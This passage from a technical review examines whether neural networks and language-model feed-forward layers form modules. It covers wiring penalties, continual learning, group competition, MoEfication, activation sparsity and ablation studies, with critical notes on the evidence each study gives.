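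The amount of specialization could still differ between ReLU and tanh networks. A ReLU unit transmits nothing for inputs that switch it off, so a few connections from ReLU units might carry less information about a digit than the same number from tanh units. Béna and Goodman did not compare the two kinds of unit.

### Wiring and function that develop together

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, let training shape the wiring instead of fixing it in advance. They used the 20 cognitive tasks that had already produced functional groups in recurrent networks without a wiring penalty. They placed 400 hidden units on a square grid and added to the loss

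λ (Σ |w| + A Σ d|w|)

The first sum covers all weights and biases. The second covers the connections between hidden units and multiplies each weight by the distance d between the two units it connects. In the main experiment, λ was 10⁻⁵ and A was 1. Units also swapped positions during training when this reduced the second sum. A swap leaves the network's computation unchanged, but it can bring strongly connected units closer together.

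Only about 100 units remained important. Liu and colleagues grouped them by task variance and found that units in the same group lay close together. To test this, they counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and measured how far each group spread across the grid. Both values were well below those of 10,000 control networks made by shuffling the positions of the important units. Networks with no penalty, or with a penalty that ignored distance, did not differ from their shuffled versions.

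That last comparison is weak evidence about how those networks are wired. If the loss doesn't depend on distance, a unit's place on the grid is arbitrary, so shuffling can't make a difference. The networks could still contain strongly connected groups scattered across the grid. Finding them would take a method that uses the weights and ignores position, such as Filan and colleagues' clustering.

The 20 tasks also don't require connected groups, because a network can solve them with hidden units that feed back only to themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore added 84 tasks that need connections between units, and spatial clusters appeared again. The researchers did not silence any group, so their only evidence for separate functions is task variance. The paper doesn't specify the activation function.

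They want groups in the wiring because functional groups can be short-lived. A group that exists only because certain inputs tend to occur together can disappear when the inputs change, as in the four-unit network.

### One module for each task

*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) report the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence. A network first learns task A, placing six plants on a dial in summer and in winter. The rule is the fixed angle between each plant's two positions. The network then learns task B, which has new plants and a rule that is the same, slightly different or very different. Finally, it is retested on task A.

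One design has a single group of 50 tanh units. The other has two modules of 25 units that share an output layer, and each module receives only the plants of its own task. Multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 2 moved both designs between rich and lazy learning.

With large initial weights, hidden activity varied in many directions and the two designs behaved alike. When the initial weights were small, activity varied in far fewer directions and the single network lost more of task A, especially when the rules were very different, while the modular network kept it. Korte and colleagues also report that in the modular network, the directions of activity for the two tasks lay closer together when the rules were more similar, a pattern that was only weak in the single network.

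Most of the modular network's stability follows from its design. While the network learns task B, the module for task A receives no input and has no biases, so its activity is zero and its weights get no gradient. Training on task B can change the answers to task A only through the four biases of the shared output layer. ReLU modules would have the same protection, because they also output zero when they receive no input. The single network's result is more informative, because that network was stable without this protection when its initial weights were large.

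The finding about directions is harder to interpret. An appendix to the June paper describes comparing activity for task A's plants with activity for task B's. In the modular network, the two tasks use different units, so the directions should be at right angles whatever the rules. The main text seems to divide the activity by season instead. The result of that comparison could vary with the rules, but it wouldn't measure how separate the tasks are.

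In further tests, the advantage of modularity shrank when both modules received all the plants. But it remained when half of the possible connections between the modules were present, which would give a Q of only 0.17, so Q is a poor guide to whether separate modules will help.

### Groups that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divide ReLU layers into groups without restricting their weights. In an image classifier, they split a layer of 512 units into four groups and make the groups compete:

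1. For each image, calculate the strength of each group's response, √(Σh²), where h is a unit's activity.
2. Keep the group with the strongest response and set the others to zero.
3. Add two terms to the loss, one that rewards a clear winner for each image and one that rewards equal use of the groups across images.

All units in a group share a second gate, which opens only when their group wins. The added terms do not use the image labels. In the main version, the groups overlap slightly and share a fixed total width, so some can grow as others shrink.

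The comparison networks were an ordinary classifier and one with a penalty that concentrates the weights within predefined groups. Mutual information measures how much information the group with the strongest response gives about an image's class. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most ln 4, or 1.39, for four groups. For the ablation test, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that most often had the strongest response to its images, then silenced one group at a time. The table gives results for 100 ImageNet classes. The ablation results come from separate runs with groups in two layers.

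| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Accuracy lost on the group's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| Penalty on wiring | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37.4 points | 15.5 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |

Competition made the groups far more informative about class, with little loss of accuracy. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. By contrast, the penalty on wiring barely increased the mutual information.

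The ablation results are less clear. The gap between own and other classes was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network, where the groups are arbitrary blocks of units, so choosing each group's classes by its responses is evidently enough to produce a gap. Competition made more difference in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. The wiring penalty gave the largest gap in the layer shown, but it divided the classes unevenly, with one group owning 69 of the 100. Mutual information alone would not reveal this imbalance.

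Rossigneux and Haroun also distinguish modular structure from useful sparse modularity, which requires the winning group to be sufficient by itself. They trained a control network with the same two loss terms but kept every group active. Its groups still came to prefer different classes, so it had modular structure. But it became less accurate when only the winning group stayed on, because the groups had come to depend on one another. The winning group was sufficient only in networks trained with the other groups switched off. Those networks also depended on their training conditions, and turning all the groups back on reduced accuracy from 58.1 to 53.5 percent in one run.

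### Inspecting a network by its wiring

The table gives an example of each combination and what it means for someone who has only the wiring.

| | Function modular | Function not clearly modular |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring modular | Liu and colleagues' network with a penalty on wiring length. The clusters in the wiring are a good guide to the functional groups. | Béna and Goodman's modules with 69 connections each way. The boundaries are real, but labelling each module with one digit would be wrong. |
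| Wiring not modular | The 20-task network without a wiring penalty. The wiring diagram would miss groups that are visible in the activity. | Béna and Goodman's modules with all 625 connections. The wiring correctly suggests no division, but other groups could exist. |

The example of modular function without modular wiring is the least certain, because Liu and colleagues tested only the units' positions on the grid. The four-unit network is a clearer case, because grouping its units by their wiring gives the wrong groups.

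The wiring alone shows whether a network has clusters, but not whether its units form functional groups. If there are clusters, data can test whether they have separate functions, for example by probing one module for the information that another is supposed to handle. If there are no clusters, the search for functional groups has to start from the units' activity. In both cases, it helps to trace the input connections as well as those between modules. In Béna and Goodman's networks and in Korte and colleagues', giving both modules the same inputs weakened their functional separation even when the number of connections between the modules stayed the same.

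## Feed-forward layers of language models

In a language model's feed-forward layers, every hidden unit receives the same inputs and connects to the same outputs, so the connections alone reveal no groups and researchers have to look for them in the units' activity. Some do this to save computation by running only the groups relevant to each input. Others want to know whether each group has a function that people can name, which requires different evidence.

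### Where the ReLU units sit

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. In the original design, a feed-forward layer is a ReLU network with one hidden layer:

FFN(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

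Each token has its own activation pattern in every feed-forward layer. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In T5-Base, a Google model, each feed-forward layer has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs.

### Why so few units are on

Before training, about half of T5-Base's feed-forward units are on for any token, because with random weights a unit's weighted sum is positive as often as negative. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that after training, an average of 2.7 percent were on, or about 83 of the 3,072 units in a layer. Wider layers had a smaller percentage of their units on, but more units on in total.

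In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, every unit was on for at least some of 409,600 tokens, but about 93.5 percent of the units were on for less than a tenth of them. Different tokens therefore use different units, and dead units, which never turn on, don't explain the sparsity.

Li and colleagues trace the drop to the start of training. Write the layer's output as f = Σ hᵢvᵢ, where hᵢ is a unit's activity and vᵢ its list of output weights, and suppose the loss is ½|f − y|². The gradient for an active unit is

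∂L/∂hᵢ = hᵢ|vᵢ|² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ − vᵢ·y

The output weights start out random with mean zero, so the last two terms average to zero. The first term is always positive, so gradient descent tends to reduce the activity of units that are on. At this stage a unit's contribution is mostly noise, and shrinking it reduces the error. This argument holds only until the output weights have adapted to the targets.

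It also doesn't explain which units end up active together. For a single unit, the term vᵢ·y can be nonzero, and in networks trained from tiny weights it determines which inputs the unit learns to respond to.

Li and colleagues also trained image transformers on random labels or on images of random pixels. Fewer than 10 percent of the units in any layer were active, although there was nothing meaningful to learn. Sparse activity is therefore weak evidence that units have meaningful functions.

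More recent models are also sparse:

| Model | Activation function | Units on for an average token |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B, 8 billion parameters | Squared ReLU | 7.3% |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU | About 18% |
| Experimental model, 1.5 billion parameters | ReLU gate | About 16% |
| The same design with a penalty on activity | ReLU gate | About 0.5% |

The first two figures come from *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to store activity without its zeros. The last two come from *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). The penalty used in that paper cut the average number of active units per layer from 911 of 5,632 to fewer than 30, with almost no loss of accuracy.

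The number of active units in the penalized model depended on the token. Fragments of web addresses and of words such as "doesn't", which usually precede predictable text, switched on few units. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" switched on many, as did the first tokens of a text. These counts may reflect how much processing a token receives, but they don't show what the units do.

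### Running only some of the groups

If most units output zero, a model could save time by not calculating them, but it would have to know in advance which ones to skip. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, predict this for whole groups of units. The name refers to mixture-of-experts models, whose designers divide layers into groups called experts and add a router that chooses among them. MoEfication looks for such groups in an ordinary trained model:

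1. Run the model on training examples and record the activity h of every unit.
2. For each pair of units n and m in a layer, add up the products hₙhₘ over all inputs. A product is zero unless both units are on, so the total measures how often and how strongly they are active together.
3. Divide the layer into groups of 32 units, keeping pairs with high totals together as far as possible.
4. Train a small network, the router, to predict each group's total activity from the layer's input.
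5. For each new input, run only the groups with the highest predictions.

T5-Large has 4,096 hidden units per layer, divided into 128 groups. The table shows its accuracy when only 20 percent of the groups run. SST-2 tests whether a film review is positive, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension. "Best groups" means the groups with the most actual activity, which would not be known in advance in a real system.

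| Groups | Choice of groups | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | All | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Active together | Router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Similar input weights | Router | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Random | Router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Active together | Best groups | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Best groups | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |

When a router selects which groups to run, grouping units that are active together reduces the accuracy loss by more than 60 percent compared with random grouping. The groups therefore reflect real patterns in which units work at the same time. But random groups also preserve most of the accuracy, so a model that still works with 80 percent of its units skipped does not necessarily contain modules.

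For 90 percent of inputs, fewer than 5 percent of T5-Large's units are on. If each unit independently had a 5 percent chance of being on, about 81 percent of random groups would contain at least one active unit, so running only 20 percent of the groups would leave out many active units. The model probably still works with random groups because a few strongly active units provide most of the output.

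Larger models needed a smaller share of their units to maintain accuracy. The largest T5 model tested, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98 percent of its original accuracy on SST-2 and MNLI with 10 percent of its units, while the smallest needed 30 to 40 percent. Running only a quarter of the units in T5-Large doubled its speed on a CPU but made it only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

The grouping method is biased towards units that are often on. Two units that are each on for a random half of the tokens are both on for about 25 percent of them, while two units that are always on for the same 5 percent are both on for only that 5 percent. If their activities are equally strong, the first pair gets the higher total even though its units are unrelated. This may help explain why the router in a small T5 model selected some groups for more than 80 percent of inputs and others for less than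 10 percent. The inputs for the rarely used groups resembled one another, which suggests that these groups are more specialized.

Models can also save computation by skipping individual units instead of groups. Cetin and colleagues did this with a penalized model of 2 billion parameters, which processed text 20.5 percent faster than an ordinary one. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used groups found in ordinary trained models to fine-tune those models as mixtures of experts. Their method adds no parameters and doesn't require knowing what any group does.

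### Looking for functions in the groups

Zhengyan Zhang, the first author of *MoEfication*, also led a study of what the groups do. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested units on 576 yes-or-no distinctions of three kinds:

- **Word senses:** 529 distinctions between two meanings of a word.
- **Facts:** 39 relations, such as might link a person to a place, for which the unit has to separate true statements from false ones.
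- **Tasks:** 8 distinctions from standard language tests, such as SST-2.

They recorded each unit's highest activity in a sentence and measured how well that activity predicted the correct answer. For each distinction, they then selected the top 1 percent of units in every layer. A unit could be selected for several distinctions.

Next they used MoEfication to divide each layer of a trained T5 model into 16 groups, and counted the selected units in each group. They called a group a functional expert if chance would produce at least that many selected units less than once in 1,000 times. The table shows the share of groups that qualified.

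| Model and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

Random groups in the trained model qualify so often because the test assumes that the 529 word-sense distinctions select their units independently, but some units are among the best for many distinctions. Any group that contains one of these units gets a high count. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows, which show a modest effect of grouping for word senses and a much larger one for facts and tasks.

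Even in the groups that qualified, the concentration was limited. For tasks, they contained on average 3.3 times as many selected units as an even spread would give. With 16 groups, this means that one group had about a fifth of the best units for a task, where an even spread would put a sixteenth. It also means that only about 3.3 percent of the group's own units were among the best for a typical task. (The average seems to count layers with no qualifying group as zero, so the concentration may be higher where such groups exist.)

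### What happened when researchers disturbed the groups

To test whether T5 depends on the groups, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues added random noise to the groups' activity instead of silencing them. They divided each of the last four layers into 96 groups and ranked the groups by how well their units predicted the answers on four tasks. Adding noise to the top 10 percent of groups in these layers, about 3 percent of all groups in the model, reduced average accuracy to roughly chance. When the share disturbed exceeded 6 percent, adding noise to groups lowered accuracy more than adding it to the same number of individually chosen units.

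The result shows that the groups matter, but not that each has its own function. The ranking added up scores from four tasks, so it favoured groups that were useful for several. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used in the ranking. Showing that the groups have separate functions would require a double dissociation.

A second experiment used Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model whose groups are built into the architecture. The team restricted the router in the last four layers to either the functional experts for a task or the other experts, and then fine-tuned the model. Average accuracy was 74.5 percent with the functional experts and 72.8 percent with the others, compared with 73.2 percent for the unrestricted model. The difference is small, perhaps partly because fine-tuning let the remaining experts adapt.

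### Groups settle before their units do

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained both kinds of model from scratch and saved copies during training. For each distinction, they ranked the groups by their units' average score and compared the rankings in successive copies. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15 percent of training. Rankings of individual units took until about 75 percent of training to settle.

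Averaging would make any group more stable than a single unit, because random changes partly cancel. But random groups settled later than the MoEfication groups, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The team concludes that a transformer first learns a coarse division of labour and then refines what each unit does.

For T5, however, the researchers identified the groups at the end of training and applied them to the earlier copies. The study therefore shows when the scores of the final groups settled, but not whether a search early in training would have found the same groups. Small changes can also add up over a long period even when successive copies closely resemble each other.

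### Smooth and multiplicative gates

T5's ReLU makes it easy to say which units are on. Most newer language models use a gated layer instead, in which each hidden unit calculates two sums and multiplies them after applying an activation function to one:

h = σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)

Here ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If σ is ReLU, as in Cetin and colleagues' models, a unit's output is still exactly zero when its first sum is negative. With smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU, almost no output is exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a unit as off.

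Researchers also have to choose which quantity to apply the threshold to. Suppose a unit's first sum is 2 and its second is 0.01. SiLU turns the first sum into 1.76, and multiplying that by the second gives an output of about 0.018. Another unit has sums of −1 and 10, which give a SiLU value of −0.27 and an output of −2.7. A threshold of 1 keeps only the first unit if it is applied to the size of the SiLU value, and only the second if it is applied to the size of the output.

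Szatkowski and colleagues compared these choices in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, using the top-p rule to remove the smallest values. The models generally tolerated the most zeros in the final products. Larger models tolerated more zeros, and the tolerable share varied by task. A threshold chosen to preserve accuracy therefore doesn't give a fixed list of active units, and it may not be the best one for finding groups.

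In an ordinary ReLU layer, units with the same gate act as one because their outputs are linear in the input while they are active. In a gated layer with ReLU, an active unit instead outputs the product of two linear sums. Squared ReLU, max(0, z)², switches on for the same inputs as an ordinary ReLU, but an active unit outputs the square of a linear sum, and a single unit usually cannot reproduce the sum of two such squares. Activation patterns can still reveal groups in these models, but they no longer specify one linear map for each input.

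### Converting a model to ReLU

Another option is to replace the smooth function with ReLU and continue training until the model recovers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues did this with BERT-Large, an older model that uses GELU. The original training took about 10,000 steps, and after 400 more the loss was close to its original value. Accuracy was 93.1 percent on SST-2, down from 93.5, and 84.8 percent on MNLI, down from 85.2. For more than 80 percent of inputs, fewer than 10 percent of the units were now on.

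According to Cetin and colleagues, later methods go further. TurboSparse applies ReLU more than once in a layer, and ProSparse fine-tunes a model with thresholds on its activity. Szatkowski and colleagues caution that conversion often needs extra training and may make a model worse. The extra training may also change which units work together, so modules found in the converted model might not exist in the original.

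Among current open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron family is the clearest candidate for direct analysis because its squared ReLU produces exact zeros. Zhu and colleagues counted the zeros in Nemotron-H-8B but did not look for groups of units. The original T5 models also produce exact zeros but are much older. Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 do not generally produce exact zeros, so analyzing them requires either a threshold for counting a unit as off or a method that uses the size of its activity.

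### A search for modules across a whole model

MoEfication divides each layer separately. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for modules that can span all the feed-forward layers. They applied their method to three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 1,200 texts from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Of these 8,400 texts, they used 7,000 to search for modules and kept the rest for testing.

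For each unit and text, they average the size of the unit's activity over all tokens, ignoring its sign. They then rescale each unit's values so that zero is its own average over the texts. This avoids the need for a threshold. Like Lu and Ester's method for image classifiers, the search groups units and inputs at the same time. Each module k consists of a set of units U_k and a set of texts S_k, and the search tries to maximize the product of two scores:

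- ξ is the average rescaled activity of units on the texts in their own module.
- B = K / Σ (1 / (|U_k||S_k|)), where K is the number of modules and |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of units and texts in module k. This score rewards modules of similar size.

The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It takes each unit in turn and moves it to the module that gives the highest product, then does the same for each text. It repeats both steps until no unit or text moves.

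The second score, B, strongly favors modules of equal size. Suppose we divide 100 units and 100 texts into two modules. If each module has 50 of each, B is 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10, B is about 198, so ξ would have to be almost 13 times as high to compensate. For the largest model with five modules, B reached about 98 percent of its maximum. The modules were therefore nearly equal in size, but this is a result of the scoring rule, not a finding about the model.

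The rules assign every unit to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap between modules is also an assumption. Yu and colleagues introduce it as a simplification that captures each unit's main function.

### What the modules seem to do

The modules scored higher than those from five standard clustering methods, as we would expect from an algorithm designed to maximize this score. In a more informative test on new texts, Yu and colleagues calculated each module's average activity for a text and trained a linear classifier to identify the text's category from these averages. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4 percent of the time. The other clustering methods gave 61 to 73 percent, and guessing would give 14 percent. The comparison did not include random groups of units, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy requires modules.

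Yu and colleagues named each module by giving a language model the texts that most activated that module and asking what the texts had in common. The labels included algorithmic programming, creative writing and non-English text. With 20 modules instead of ten, the programming and writing modules seemed to split into narrower ones, which the researchers interpret as a hierarchy.

In the model with 3 billion parameters, the module for direct queries had most of its units in early layers, while the one for algorithmic programming peaked at layer 23. A module for non-English text was concentrated in the early and late layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model may convert such text to an English-like form and back.

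These labels describe the texts that activate a module, not what the module contributes to the answer. A module labelled "programming" could respond to the format of programming questions without helping to solve them. Yu and colleagues report no ablation, so their evidence doesn't show whether the model depends on these modules. A direct check would be to silence the programming module and test the model on both programming and writing.

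### Silencing units for language and reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes ablation but starts from known tasks. It identifies the units that matter most for each of 46 tasks in six models. Silencing the units for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 percent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. The models then made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. Silencing the units for physical reasoning instead led the models to reach wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

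This is close to a double dissociation, and it is stronger evidence that units have nameable functions than the labels from Yu and colleagues' search. Closed gates guarantee such a result for two groups of ReLU units that are never on together, but the tasks here don't guarantee it, because a model needs language to answer a reasoning question. However, the language units were the most selective, so the same separation may not hold for every ability.

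The study selected units by their importance for a task, not by whether they were active together. It therefore shows that some abilities depend on different units, but not that the units for an ability switch on and off as a group. An ability may also depend on directions in activity that do not match any set of units, as with the directions for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL.

Some units don't fit a division by task. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of units that stay highly active across different tasks. Yu and colleagues' search would still have to assign each of these units to a single module. The search rescales every unit around its own average, so the assignment would depend on the unit's small variations between texts, not on its consistently high activity.
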